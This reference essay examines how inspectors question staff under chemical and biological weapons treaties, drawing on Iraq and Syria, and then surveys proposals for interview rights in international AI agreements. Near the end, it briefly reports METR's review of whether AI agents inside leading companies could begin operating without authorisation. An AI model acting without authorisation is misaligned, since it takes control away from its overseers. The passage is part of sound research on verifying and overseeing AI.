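A challenge inspection would have been a harder test of paragraph 46, but no state appears to have requested one since the convention entered into force in 1997. Tucker noted in 2002 that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. He expected governments deciding whether to request one to weigh the politics, the risk to their intelligence sources and the chance that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

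Eight countries, including Brazil, India, Britain and the United States, had by then held practice challenge inspections, generally with teams of about ten. The British ones took place at government sites and produced some advice on answering questions. Officials who did not know an answer were to say nothing until they had found it, because a wrong or partial answer would do more damage than a delay. Where a site had no particular secrets, they were to be open, but when the hosts seemed too helpful, the inspectors grew suspicious and felt they were being led.

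British inspectors learned to pay attention to face-to-face impressions and to the tension that builds if either side is pushy or defensive, none of which a written reply from a ministry conveys. But these were exercises between colleagues, and they can't show how a guilty host would use its right to object. No real case has settled whether a host may negotiate away interviews in a challenge inspection, as the American commentary on the treaty suggests it may.

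### Iraq in the 1990s

Governments were still negotiating the chemical convention when UN inspectors arrived in Iraq in 1991. Iraq had lost the Gulf War, and the ceasefire terms in Security Council resolution 687 required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected the chemical, biological and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear programme. The inspectors were backed by economic sanctions and the threat of force, so their legal position was far stronger than that of any OPCW team.

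Iraqi officials, whom the inspectors called minders, nevertheless sat in on interviews. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that interviews in the 1990s had yielded much valuable information, but that the presence and interruptions of Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated some of the people being interviewed.

Questioning under those conditions helped expose the biological programme. Iraq at first admitted only to military research. UNSCOM then learned that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, and asked what it was for. Officials answered that hospitals needed it for diagnosis, but hospitals use small packs, and much of Iraq's medium had arrived in drums of 25 kilograms or more. The inspectors could keep returning to the point because they had the suppliers' figures,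 and on 1 July 1995 Iraq conceded that it had produced biological agents in bulk.

Iraq continued to deny having put biological agents into weapons until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to UNSCOM there. Within days the Iraqi government admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents and handed over a large store of documents, which it said Kamel had hidden. Kamel went back to Iraq in February 1996, and armed members of his clan killed him within days.

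Minders did not stop the inspectors from getting a major admission. It came when the team already held evidence that contradicted the official answer, and a fuller admission came when a witness got out of the country. With questions alone, the inspectors would presumably have kept getting the official answer about hospitals.

### Resolution 1441 and the private interviews of 2003

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. When the Security Council sent inspectors back under resolution 1441 of 8 November 2002, it tried to remove the minders. Iraq had to provide "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone the inspectors wished to interview. The inspectors could choose the manner and place of the interview, hold it outside Iraq, and help the interviewee's family to travel as well. They alone could decide whether an Iraqi official attended. No treaty clause on chemical or biological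 weapons gives inspectors interview powers nearly this broad.

The resolution also entitled the inspectors to the names of everyone who had worked in the weapons programmes. Iraq supplied about 400. Blix compared this list with more than 3,500 people whom UNSCOM had interviewed in the 1990s or knew of from documents, and Iraq then added about 80 names. A right to interview anybody is of limited use to inspectors who don't know whom to ask for, but UNSCOM's files partly made up for the names Iraq left out.

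Few people accepted an interview on the inspectors' terms. Blix's organisation, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), and the IAEA under Mohamed ElBaradei reported their progress to the Security Council at three meetings:

| Meeting | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2003 | 11 people asked, none willing to talk without an Iraqi official | the first people asked also wanted an official present |
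| 14 February 2003 | three interviews on its terms, all just before talks in Baghdad | four interviews without an official, each taped by the interviewee |
| 7 March 2003 | 38 people asked in all, 10 accepted, seven of them in the last week | two in ten days with neither an official nor a tape |

In the first weeks, interviewees insisted on meeting at the offices of Iraq's own monitoring directorate or at least having an official with them. Blix thought they might want evidence that they had told the inspectors nothing the authorities would dislike. ElBaradei reported that the IAEA's early interviewees had insisted on recording the conversation and keeping the tape. The tapes served the same purpose, because the government could later hear every word of a private interview.

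A scientist could also have a more innocent reason to want a recording. In Baghdad in February 2003, a misquoted scientist might have helped start a war, and a tape was the only protection against being misquoted. The inspectors could not tell which motive a scientist had. Blix wanted interviews with no third party and no tape because those would be the most credible.

The table also suggests that the government controlled how often scientists agreed to interviews. The first three interviews took place just before high-level talks, and the numbers rose again in March as war approached. Iraqi officials maintained that each scientist was free to choose, and had promised in January to encourage people to accept. If that encouragement explains the increase, the earlier refusals were probably less the scientists' own choice than they appeared.

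Interviews abroad would have done more to reduce the fear of reprisal, and American officials pressed for them. Blix was reluctant at first and said publicly that he would not abduct anybody or run a defection agency. On 7 March he told the Security Council that it was hard to exclude undue influence inside Iraq and that he would shortly request interviews elsewhere. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March without having held any abroad. A scientist interviewed abroad could have taken only some of her relatives with her, leaving the rest within the government's reach.

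Iraq said it had destroyed its remaining chemical and biological weapons by itself in 1991, without keeping adequate records. Interviews in 2003 were meant to fill that gap. In February, Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons, and Blix welcomed the list as a source of witnesses. But memory was a weak substitute for records, because a participant could honestly describe tipping chemicals into a pit twelve years earlier and still be unable to say how many litres there had been.

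Governments that favoured war cited the refusals as signs of concealment. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council on 5 February that Iraq had threatened its scientists to keep them from talking. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that could question detained officials at length, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The scientists may well have been afraid, but they weren't concealing an arsenal. An inspector who treats a refusal as evidence of a violation has to allow for the possibility that the person fears the government even though it has no weapons left to hide.

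### Rules for questioning victims and witnesses

When inspectors investigate an alleged attack, their main informants are the people who were there, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate clause on interviewing them. Paragraph 21 of Part XI of the Verification Annex, as reproduced by Acts Online, a South African legislation site, lets inspectors interview eyewitnesses, people the attack may have affected, medical staff, and others who treated or came into contact with the victims. Inspectors may also examine the victims, see their medical histories, if there are any, and take part in autopsies.

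Paragraph 21 doesn't mention host representatives. Special rules displace the general ones only where the two differ, so whether officials must stay out of interviews depends on whether this omission counts as a difference.

Paragraph 46's requirement that an official attend probably does not apply to interviews with a farmer or a child in a shelter, because it is part of a right to interview "facility personnel". Paragraph 21 gives the team a separate right to question such people and does not require an official to be present. It is less clear whether paragraph 46 covers doctors, since a hospital that the team visits might count as a facility.

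Paragraph 49, by contrast, lets the host observe all the team's verification activities, not only those at facilities, and nothing in paragraph 21 contradicts it. The better reading is therefore that officials may attend interviews on their own territory if the host insists, but that the interview can go ahead without them. The accused state's escorts have no right to follow a witness who has crossed a border.

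The guidelines for the UN Secretary-General's investigations also leave open who may be in the room, though they ask planners to consider "the involvement and consent" of the state that receives the mission, as UNODA sets out. Most of the advice is about technique. Investigators should ask unambiguous questions, avoid leading the witness and let people tell what they "saw, heard or felt". They should adapt their manner to cultural habits that might make someone hold back. Witnesses should also sketch a map of the incident and, where possible, the munition and its markings, which the team can later compare with the crater.

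The guidelines' secrecy provisions protect the host state more concretely than the witness. Experts and laboratories must promise to keep everything about an investigation confidential. UNODA's *Measures to protect the confidentiality of investigations* allows the host state to control access to sensitive information and areas, and to designate what it provides as confidential. The promise to handle interviews confidentially has no comparable mechanism, and it can't help a witness whose own government listened to the interview.

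A UN team used this mechanism in Syria in August 2013, before the country had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. With the Syrian government's agreement, the team entered the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus days after a sarin attack there and interviewed more than 50 survivors, medical staff and rescue workers. Opposition groups held the suburbs, so the interviews took place outside government-controlled territory.

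### The fact-finding mission in Syria

Syria joined the convention that autumn, and reports of chlorine attacks followed in the spring of 2014. The OPCW's Director-General responded by setting up a fact-finding mission under his general authority, without formally opening a Part XI investigation. Member states and the Security Council later endorsed the mission. Its task was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. Other bodies were responsible for identifying who had used them until 2018, when the OPCW formed a separate team to do so.

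Violence soon forced the mission to hold interviews abroad. In May 2014 gunmen attacked its convoy on the way to the town of Kafr Zita and briefly held some of the team. In a neighbouring country, the team then interviewed 37 people from three villages, and their accounts were central to its conclusion later that year that chlorine had been used as a weapon. After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the mission did not visit the town and again relied on witnesses it met outside Syria.

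The team's method gave interviewees more control than anything in Part II of the Verification Annex. The team explained the procedure, asked interviewees to sign a consent form, and recorded sound and video only if they agreed. Interviewees first told their story without interruption, then answered follow-up questions. No Syrian official attended the interviews abroad.

When the Syrian government alleged that its opponents had used chemicals, it wanted the mission to come to Damascus. In 2015 the mission went there to investigate reports that soldiers had been gassed in the suburb of Jobar, and interviewed men whom the government had put forward as victims. It could not say with confidence whether anyone had used a chemical as a weapon, although some of the soldiers might have inhaled an irritant. The government had a strong interest in helping with these interviews, but the mission lacked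 good evidence from the time of the incident to compare with the soldiers' accounts.

Syria and Russia objected to the mission's reliance on witnesses abroad. They argued that groups tied to the opposition had helped to find the witnesses, and that the team had drawn conclusions about places it hadn't visited. The complaint about selection is a serious one, because a mission that can't enter a village depends on intermediaries to find witnesses, and people who fled an area may differ from those who stayed. The mission compared accounts with one another and with medical records, samples and videos. This reduced the risk of a skewed account, but the mission still couldn't hear from witnesses whom nobody had introduced.

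The selection of witnesses became a public dispute after the attack on Douma in April 2018. The mission entered the town after a delay and interviewed about three dozen people over the following months, some in Damascus and more in another country. Meanwhile, Russia flew 17 people from Douma to The Hague to say that no chemical attack had taken place. According to the Russian ambassador, OPCW experts questioned six of them. The OPCW had asked Russia to let the mission conduct its own interviews first, and the United States, Britain and France stayed away from the event. In 2019 the mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon.

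Russia kept objecting after the Syrian government it had defended fell. On 3 September 2026, the Russian delegate told the Security Council that the Secretariat's past methods were wrong, though he praised the new Syrian government's cooperation, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). He wanted clear, verifiable evidence before anyone blamed the former authorities, and pointed out that armed groups had held much of the country during the war.

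### Questioning the officials behind the declaration

Another OPCW group, the Declaration Assessment Team, spent ten years from 2014 questioning the Syrian government about gaps in its 2013 declaration of its chemical weapons programme. The team's sources were officials and scientists whom the government made available, mostly in Damascus. The team thus depended on the government it was investigating for both witnesses and records.

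The questioning led Syria to disclose more of its programme. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitoring group, the team had raised 26 issues by October 2024 and Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, each time acknowledging parts of the programme it had left out. The government apparently disclosed the programme in pieces and never gave a complete account. The Secretariat still could not call the declaration accurate or complete.

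From 2021 Syria also refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, which was more effective than sending an official to listen. A host can weaken every interview by keeping out the person who knows the file best, whatever the rules on attendance. The refusal also delayed the next round of talks for a long time. When the twenty-fifth round finally met, the UAE Mission to the UN welcomed it in a statement to the Security Council. UN Geneva (2025) described the whole period as "11 years of obstruction".

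### Former programme staff after December 2024

The treaty did not change when Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, so the new government has the same rights over interviews as the old one. The Director-General visited Damascus on 8 February 2025, and the first inspectors followed in March. Levant News' *Damascus reveals secret chemical weapons sites of previous regime* (2025) quoted the OPCW's summary of the March visit, which reported security escorts and "unlimited access" to sites and individuals.

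Syria's new authorities cooperated, but at first they did not know the full extent of the weapons programme. Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reported that in April the experts met newly appointed officials, including the new head of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the institution long suspected of running the programme. Someone new to the post could give the experts access but could hardly explain what his predecessors had done. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), its monthly report for August, recorded that the authorities admitted they did not know which parts of the programme were undeclared. More than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones might have been involved.

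The former staff did know. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that by May 2026 the Secretariat had held "multiple rounds of interviews with former chemical weapons experts". It had also visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. It judged from the interviews, samples and documents that at least four of those locations might need to be declared. An earlier OPCW report (2026) also listed the interviews and sample results among the grounds for deciding where to look further. The identification team, which looks for those responsible for attacks, first travelled to Syria in June 2025 and began listing persons of interest.

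On 10 March 2026 the Security Council heard that fighting in the region had put site visits on hold but that teams were still interviewing people and reading documents, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). A week later the OPCW's staff left the country. But the Secretariat postponed until June all interviews of witnesses to alleged attacks that had been planned from late February through April.

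Inspectors made the largest discovery in May 2026, when they found dozens of chemical munitions, separately stored chemicals and thousands of pages of documents at undeclared locations in northern and central Syria. Hammoud (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency, in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, that some of the bombs and rockets were of the types used at Khan Shaykhun and in Ghouta. Syria amended its declaration in June, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under verification since 2014.

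It is hard to say how much of this came from interviews. The Syrian authorities had already handed over 34 boxes of documents in January and three more, with over 7,500 pages, in March. The inspectors could have learned of the sites from any of these sources. The OPCW doesn't say how many people were interviewed, attribute any particular find to a particular witness, or record whether government officials sat in on the interviews.

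Inspectors can face obstacles even when the government cooperates. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo after Syria had reported them to the Secretariat, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In July 2025, Israeli air strikes hit a Damascus ministry building where inspectors had been meeting officials, delaying the next visit. Of the 26 issues raised under Assad, 19 were still open in August 2025, and delegates gave the same number at the Security Council meeting of September 2026. The Secretariat may be holding them open until it has reassessed the whole programme, but access to former staff has not yet led it to close any of them.

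The witnesses now have a different reason to keep quiet, because they could be prosecuted. al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026) reported that Syria's representative to the OPCW disclosed in May 2026 the arrest of 18 people suspected of involvement in the old programme. In September, Syria told the Security Council that it was preparing its first trial over the use of chemical weapons. The Secretariat also passes information to a UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions. A chemist who once filled sarin rockets can help inspectors find the rest of them, but he may incriminate himself by doing so, and neither paragraph 46 nor Part XI offers him immunity or a lawyer.

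### How far the host's presence explains the results

An official's presence makes some witnesses less candid. Blix reported intimidation in the 1990s, and he called the first three interviews that UNMOVIC held on its own terms informative. But most of the people UNMOVIC approached still declined after resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview them in private, which suggests that the official's presence was not the main obstacle. Witnesses had to go home afterwards, and the government knew whom the inspectors had asked for.

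Syria is the better comparison because its government changed while the interview clause stayed the same. The old government supplied officials who conceded one omission at a time, while the new one gave inspectors access to individuals and documents and had no stake in defending its predecessor's declaration. This suggests that whether the host has something to protect matters much more than whether its representatives attend the interviews. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors gained access to sites, archives and former staff at the same time, and the staff no longer had to fear Assad.

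In the interviews held abroad, witnesses could speak without Syrian officials listening, and the mission obtained detailed accounts. But the officials' absence gave Syria and Russia grounds to attack the choice of witnesses, which they did for years. A host representative who has heard the testimony can still dispute it, but will find it harder to claim that the inspectors invented it or coached the witness.

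Several failures had little to do with who was present at the interviews. Honest witnesses in Iraq could not prove what they said because records were missing. Syria's new officials did not know the answers. War closed roads and delayed interviews, a visa refusal kept out an expert, and the people who knew the most faced prison. The most successful questioning, about Iraq's growth medium, took place with minders present and relied on the suppliers' figures, which the Iraqi government could not alter.

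## Questioning staff in proposals for AI agreements, 2024 to 2026

No agreement between states yet limits how powerful an AI system a company may build, so interview rules for AI inspections exist only in proposals, which researchers have been publishing since 2024. Most proposals cover questioning staff in a few sentences and concentrate on the specialised chips that AI systems run on, because inspectors can count chips.

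### The first proposals

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, described ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres or unauthorised training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. One was to inspect the developer. An international team would visit the company, review its code, check whether it was keeping its safety commitments and hold "semi-structured interviews with key personnel" to hear the staff's security concerns. The interviewer would start from prepared questions but could follow up.

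Wasil and colleagues also argued that regular in-person interviews would give a potential whistleblower a chance to speak, since a state hiding a breach could stop its employees from contacting inspectors. They noted that a developer might defeat an inspection by concealing code or moving the work to an organisation that had not registered as an AI developer. They did not say who counts as key personnel, who else attends the interview or what happens if somebody refuses to answer.

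Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including claims about how a company develops its models and how many chips a factory makes. They noted that interviews also had strong precedent, whereas most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used.

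*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes inspections with staff interviews, like those the IAEA conducts at nuclear sites, as a possible "ultimate aspiration" for an international AI agency. It notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. The two views are compatible, because interviews need no new technology but do require a government to let foreign officials conduct them.

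### Why inspectors would want to talk to researchers

Counting chips would not be enough if an agreement also restricted research, because better training methods let a developer get more out of the same chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogued 28 ways to check such a restriction. About half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight high-end chips provide, and Scher knew of no way to find every cluster that small. Such a cluster is easy to overlook, like the single vial that worried the biological weapons experts. But only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, and inspectors could try to talk to them.

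The inspectors would ask these researchers whether they had done any banned work since the restrictions took effect. Scher lists methods for finding secret projects in order of priority and puts interviews fourth, after whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering. Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for the right to interview facility personnel, but does not mention that paragraph 46 requires host representatives to attend. Under Scher's proposal, the researcher's home country "might oversee the interview" to guard against misconduct, presumably by the interviewers.

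Alternatively, at least five employees from different divisions would sign a statement that their organisation is doing no restricted research. Scher considers this cheap but useless against a highly competent violator.

### Private conversations and narrow questions

The most detailed safeguards are in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. It sets out six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology to monitor chips, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Unlike whistleblowers, interviewees may reveal a breach by accident, for instance when two employees' accounts conflict. To protect company secrets, inspectors would keep to a narrow range of questions that both sides had agreed on.

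Baker and colleagues present most of their practical rules as part of whistleblower programmes, but the rules amount to a procedure for private interviews. The host would periodically send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspecting side had physically secured. Every visit could last the same length of time so that a long conversation would not expose anyone.

During the visit, the inspector could ask the employee to check her employer's declarations about her own work. If the declarations were secret, she could read them on a computer while one representative from each side supervised without seeing the screen or keyboard. This would keep the declarations from the inspectors and keep the host from seeing what she looked at. Even an employee who knew nothing about a breach might notice that a declared project was not the one she had worked on.

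The host would also have some protection, because its employees could tell it if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. But this makes the interview less private, since a government entitled to ask whether the inspectors behaved properly can also ask what the employee said.

A host might send the wrong people to interviews. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check names against publications and social media, and test whether each person knows what the job requires. Impostors could also report the deception. Interviewing everyone would be impractical at the largest suppliers, such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has roughly 100,000 employees, so inspectors would focus on the most relevant staff.

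Staff with useful knowledge need not be scientists. An AI researcher might notice a false declaration about a model, but a hidden data centre would also involve builders, maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers and finance staff. Biological weapons experts reasoned similarly in the early 1990s that an ordinary employee can know about a locked room without knowing what is in it.

### How far the authors trust the answers

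Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of interviews as "unclear" because it depends on whether accomplices can lie without getting caught. Their optimism rests on the difficulty of keeping a secret among hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. But those were commercial projects that the companies had no reason to hide, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator could use a small group of vetted and closely watched staff.

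Harack, Trager and colleagues are more sceptical in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford. An agreement might give inspectors the right to interview anyone in a designated group and oblige those people to tell the truth. Harack and colleagues consider this useful where the stakes are low, because a government then has little reason to make an extraordinary effort to deceive. Where the stakes are high, the government can keep knowledgeable people away from the inspectors and give sensitive work only to loyal staff. It can also threaten employees or their families in private, and even a government that has made no such threats cannot prove it.

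Harack and colleagues also doubt that governments would accept strong interview rights, since an employee might reveal information important to national security. They consider reducing each employee's report to a single yes-or-no signal, combined with many others before either side sees the result. This would protect secrets and make it harder to identify a whistleblower, but it would also remove the follow-up questions that make an interview useful. They assume that whistleblower programmes can help in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects, so they concentrate on monitoring hardware.

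The record in Iraq supports the sceptics on two points. Most of the scientists UN inspectors approached in 2003 declined a private interview, and Iraq had not volunteered for the rules that allowed such interviews. Still, interviews can make deception harder even if they would not catch a careful violator. Baker and colleagues make the stronger case because they combine interviews with other methods. For example, someone who tampers with a monitoring device becomes another potential witness.

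Interviews under the two 2026 proposals and the RAND paper could also become less useful if AI systems take over the research, a problem chemical inspectors never had. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect, which would leave fewer human witnesses to a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the breach.

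Scher would sponsor research into lie detection and use even unreliable results as a reason to investigate further, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detectors would strengthen interviews, but do not recommend developing them because governments could so easily abuse them.

### A draft treaty with an interview clause

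*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty that would prohibit large training runs and restrict research that could lead to AI far more capable than humans. Article IX lists interviews among the ways to verify the research restrictions. The United States and China would conduct the interviews, a new research controls division would coordinate them, and the researcher's home state "may" oversee them to prevent misconduct.

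The clause covers researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring areas. Because coverage depends on the person rather than the building, it could include somebody who has left a laboratory, whom paragraph 46 does not clearly cover. But the clause does not clearly cover the electricians and accountants who might know about a hidden data centre.

The interview clause is also much weaker than it first appears. Article IX says only that the verification methods "could include" interviews, and leaves the division to develop that option. The clause does not specify whether the researcher must consent or answer, what the interviewers may ask, or what follows a refusal. The drafters expected to leave much of the detail to annexes.

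Home-state oversight would make less difference to researchers from the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, than to researchers from elsewhere. If American and Chinese officials question an American researcher together, her own government is already one of the interviewers. A French or Indian researcher would face officials from two foreign powers. The results go to the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so researchers in both countries would have to assume that their own government might learn what they said.

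The draft agreement is much stronger on reprisals. Article X prohibits dismissal, prosecution, threats and other retaliation against anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, and against their family members and close associates. It also cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent such disclosures and offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. A researcher who revealed a breach during an interview would apparently qualify. It is less clear whether the article protects a researcher who refused to answer, or whose answer was awkward but not evidence of a breach.

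The same article provides for challenge inspections but sets no terms for interviews during them. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours. Officials could search people leaving the site, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state cannot block an inspection alone.

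### Inspectors inside the laboratory

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. A week later, the AI Frontiers guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argued that human inspectors could serve the same purpose without new technology. Under its proposed "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading laboratories of both countries. They could look at hardware and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything.

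The inspectors would enforce detailed limits, such as a ban on AI systems designing their successors. They might first look at the largest computing jobs, check whether these served prohibited research and then question the employees involved. The company's own AI agents could help them search the records. According to the commentary, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so an inspector could compare an engineer's explanation with what the engineer typed that day.

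This would avoid a common weakness of interviews, which is that the inspector has only the witness's word. In Iraq, the questions about growth medium worked because inspectors had figures from the suppliers. The comparison is imperfect because the Iraqi government did not control the suppliers, whereas an AI company keeps its own logs and might falsify them or do banned work on other machines. AI Frontiers proposes looking for hidden projects by tracking chip production and sales, satellite images and electricity use. These methods would work better for finding large data centres than for finding the small research clusters that worry Scher.

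The proposal would give up secrecy that most governments tried to protect in earlier negotiations. AI Frontiers argues that rival states can already steal AI companies' secrets, partly by bribing or coercing employees, so inspections would expose little more. This will not convince a government that still hopes to protect those secrets. Daily contact with foreign inspectors could also expose employees to more pressure, particularly those with relatives in the inspectors' country.

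The commentary compares the proposed inspectors' power to question employees with practice at banks and nuclear power plants, but domestic regulators supervise those facilities under national law. It cites American and Russian inspectors' counts of nuclear warheads as its international precedent. Counting warheads requires access to a base but reveals little about what the people there think or say to each other. The commentary does not explain which questions an employee could refuse to answer or whether a government official could attend the interview.

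Applying the six questions from the beginning of this reference to the main proposals shows how much they leave open:

| | Draft agreement | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | AI Frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom may inspectors question? | researchers with past or neighbouring work | relevant employees, including suppliers' staff | anyone in a designated group | laboratory employees |
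| Whose consent? | not specified | not specified | not specified | not specified |
| Who is in the room? | US and Chinese officials; home state may oversee | employee and inspector, in private | not specified | not specified |
| What may inspectors ask? | not specified | narrow questions agreed by both sides | not specified | questions about the employee's work |
| What follows a refusal? | not specified | a state's refusal to cooperate could count as a breach | not specified | not specified |
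| Who receives the record? | reports go to the Executive Council | not specified | not specified | not specified |

### Who would send the interviewers

Earlier treaties give some indication of who might question staff under an AI agreement. At a research event in April 2026, several teams used a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 verification arrangements agreed between 1959 and 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that states inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements between two states. An international body carried out inspections in nearly half of the arrangements with more members.

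International bodies ran nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, but only about a fifth of all arrangements. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters when relations are adversarial. For the near term, they recommend that governments oversee laboratories under two-state agreements while states prepare an international inspectorate.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the same data to argue for a new organisation modelled partly on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. The proposal does not mention interviewing staff.

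By these figures, joint American and Chinese teams would fit the usual pattern for agreements between two states, and a wider treaty would more likely use international staff. But the data cover only what states agreed to, so they cannot show which inspectors got better answers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also identify pay as a practical obstacle. OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Interviewers need to understand an engineer's explanation to know what to ask next, but people with that expertise could probably get a much better-paid job at the company.

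### Access that companies already grant

The nearest existing practice is voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without authorisation. The four companies gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had previously had.

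Staff testimony already matters in such assessments. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. METR was therefore reviewing answers that the company itself had collected. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews, each with an appendix on its methods.

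Such access depends on each company's agreement and gives governments no treaty rights. A Chinese official who doubted METR's account of an American laboratory could not use that access to question the laboratory's staff.

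## What an AI agreement could keep from these clauses and what it would have to change

If governments agreed to restrict AI development, their inspectors would need a treaty right to question company staff, and the chemical and biological clauses are the obvious starting point. Nobody has tried these clauses in an AI laboratory, so judgments about how they would work there are inferences from their wording, the inspections in Iraq and Syria, and the access companies now grant.

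An AI agreement could probably keep, with small changes, the link between questions and the inspection mandate, the written reasons for relevance, and the record of refusals. Other parts fit badly because AI staff often work far from the machines they use, private companies hold most of the information, and the most useful questions involve trade secrets.

### Whom may inspectors question?

Paragraph 46 covers "any facility personnel", which works well at a chemical plant because the people who run the reactors have to be there. But an AI researcher can start a training run from home, using another company's chips in another country. If the "facility" is the data centre, inspectors can interview technicians who may not know whose run it was. If it is the developer's head office, the host can argue that the clause doesn't cover contractors and remote staff.

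The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a case in which a company is based in one country, its employee works in a second, and the chips the employee operates are in a third. The draft makes each state responsible for preventing its share of the banned work, but the interview clause does not specify which state must make the employee available.

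The biological draft's clause on facility investigations has the same geographical limit. Its rules for field investigations are a better model because a disputed paragraph would also let inspectors request interviews with people who have left the area. Inspectors would have needed medical evidence to make such a request. In an AI inspection, a log entry naming the person could replace that evidence.

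Drafters could also define coverage by profession, as the draft AI agreement does for researchers. The same draft's whistleblower article has a wider list that includes contractors, suppliers, public officials and anyone else with material information. Copying that list into the interview clause would cover other staff who might notice a breach, but it would expose very many people to questioning by foreign officials. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and the main chip hardware companies about a million employees. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression or excessive surveillance, and an unlimited right to summon people would make such misuse easier.

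A narrower rule would cover anyone who could start, approve or alter the work under inspection during the period named in the mandate, and anyone who supervised them. Inspectors could use the permission lists that companies need to run their systems to check whether the host had left anyone out. This rule would miss an accountant or security guard who knows about a hidden data centre, so challenge inspections of undeclared sites would need a broader rule.

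### Whose consent does an interview need?

| Consent required | Case for it | Likely failure in an AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| None stated, as in paragraph 46 | the host cannot use a consent rule to block the interview | the employee's rights depend on national law |
| Host state's, disputed in the biological draft | governments would join more readily | an accused government can veto the questioning |
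| Employee's, also disputed there | an unwilling witness is unlikely to help | the employer or the state tells staff to decline |
| Company's, as under US rules for routine chemical inspections | respects property rights | a company under suspicion can gain time by making the government seek a warrant |

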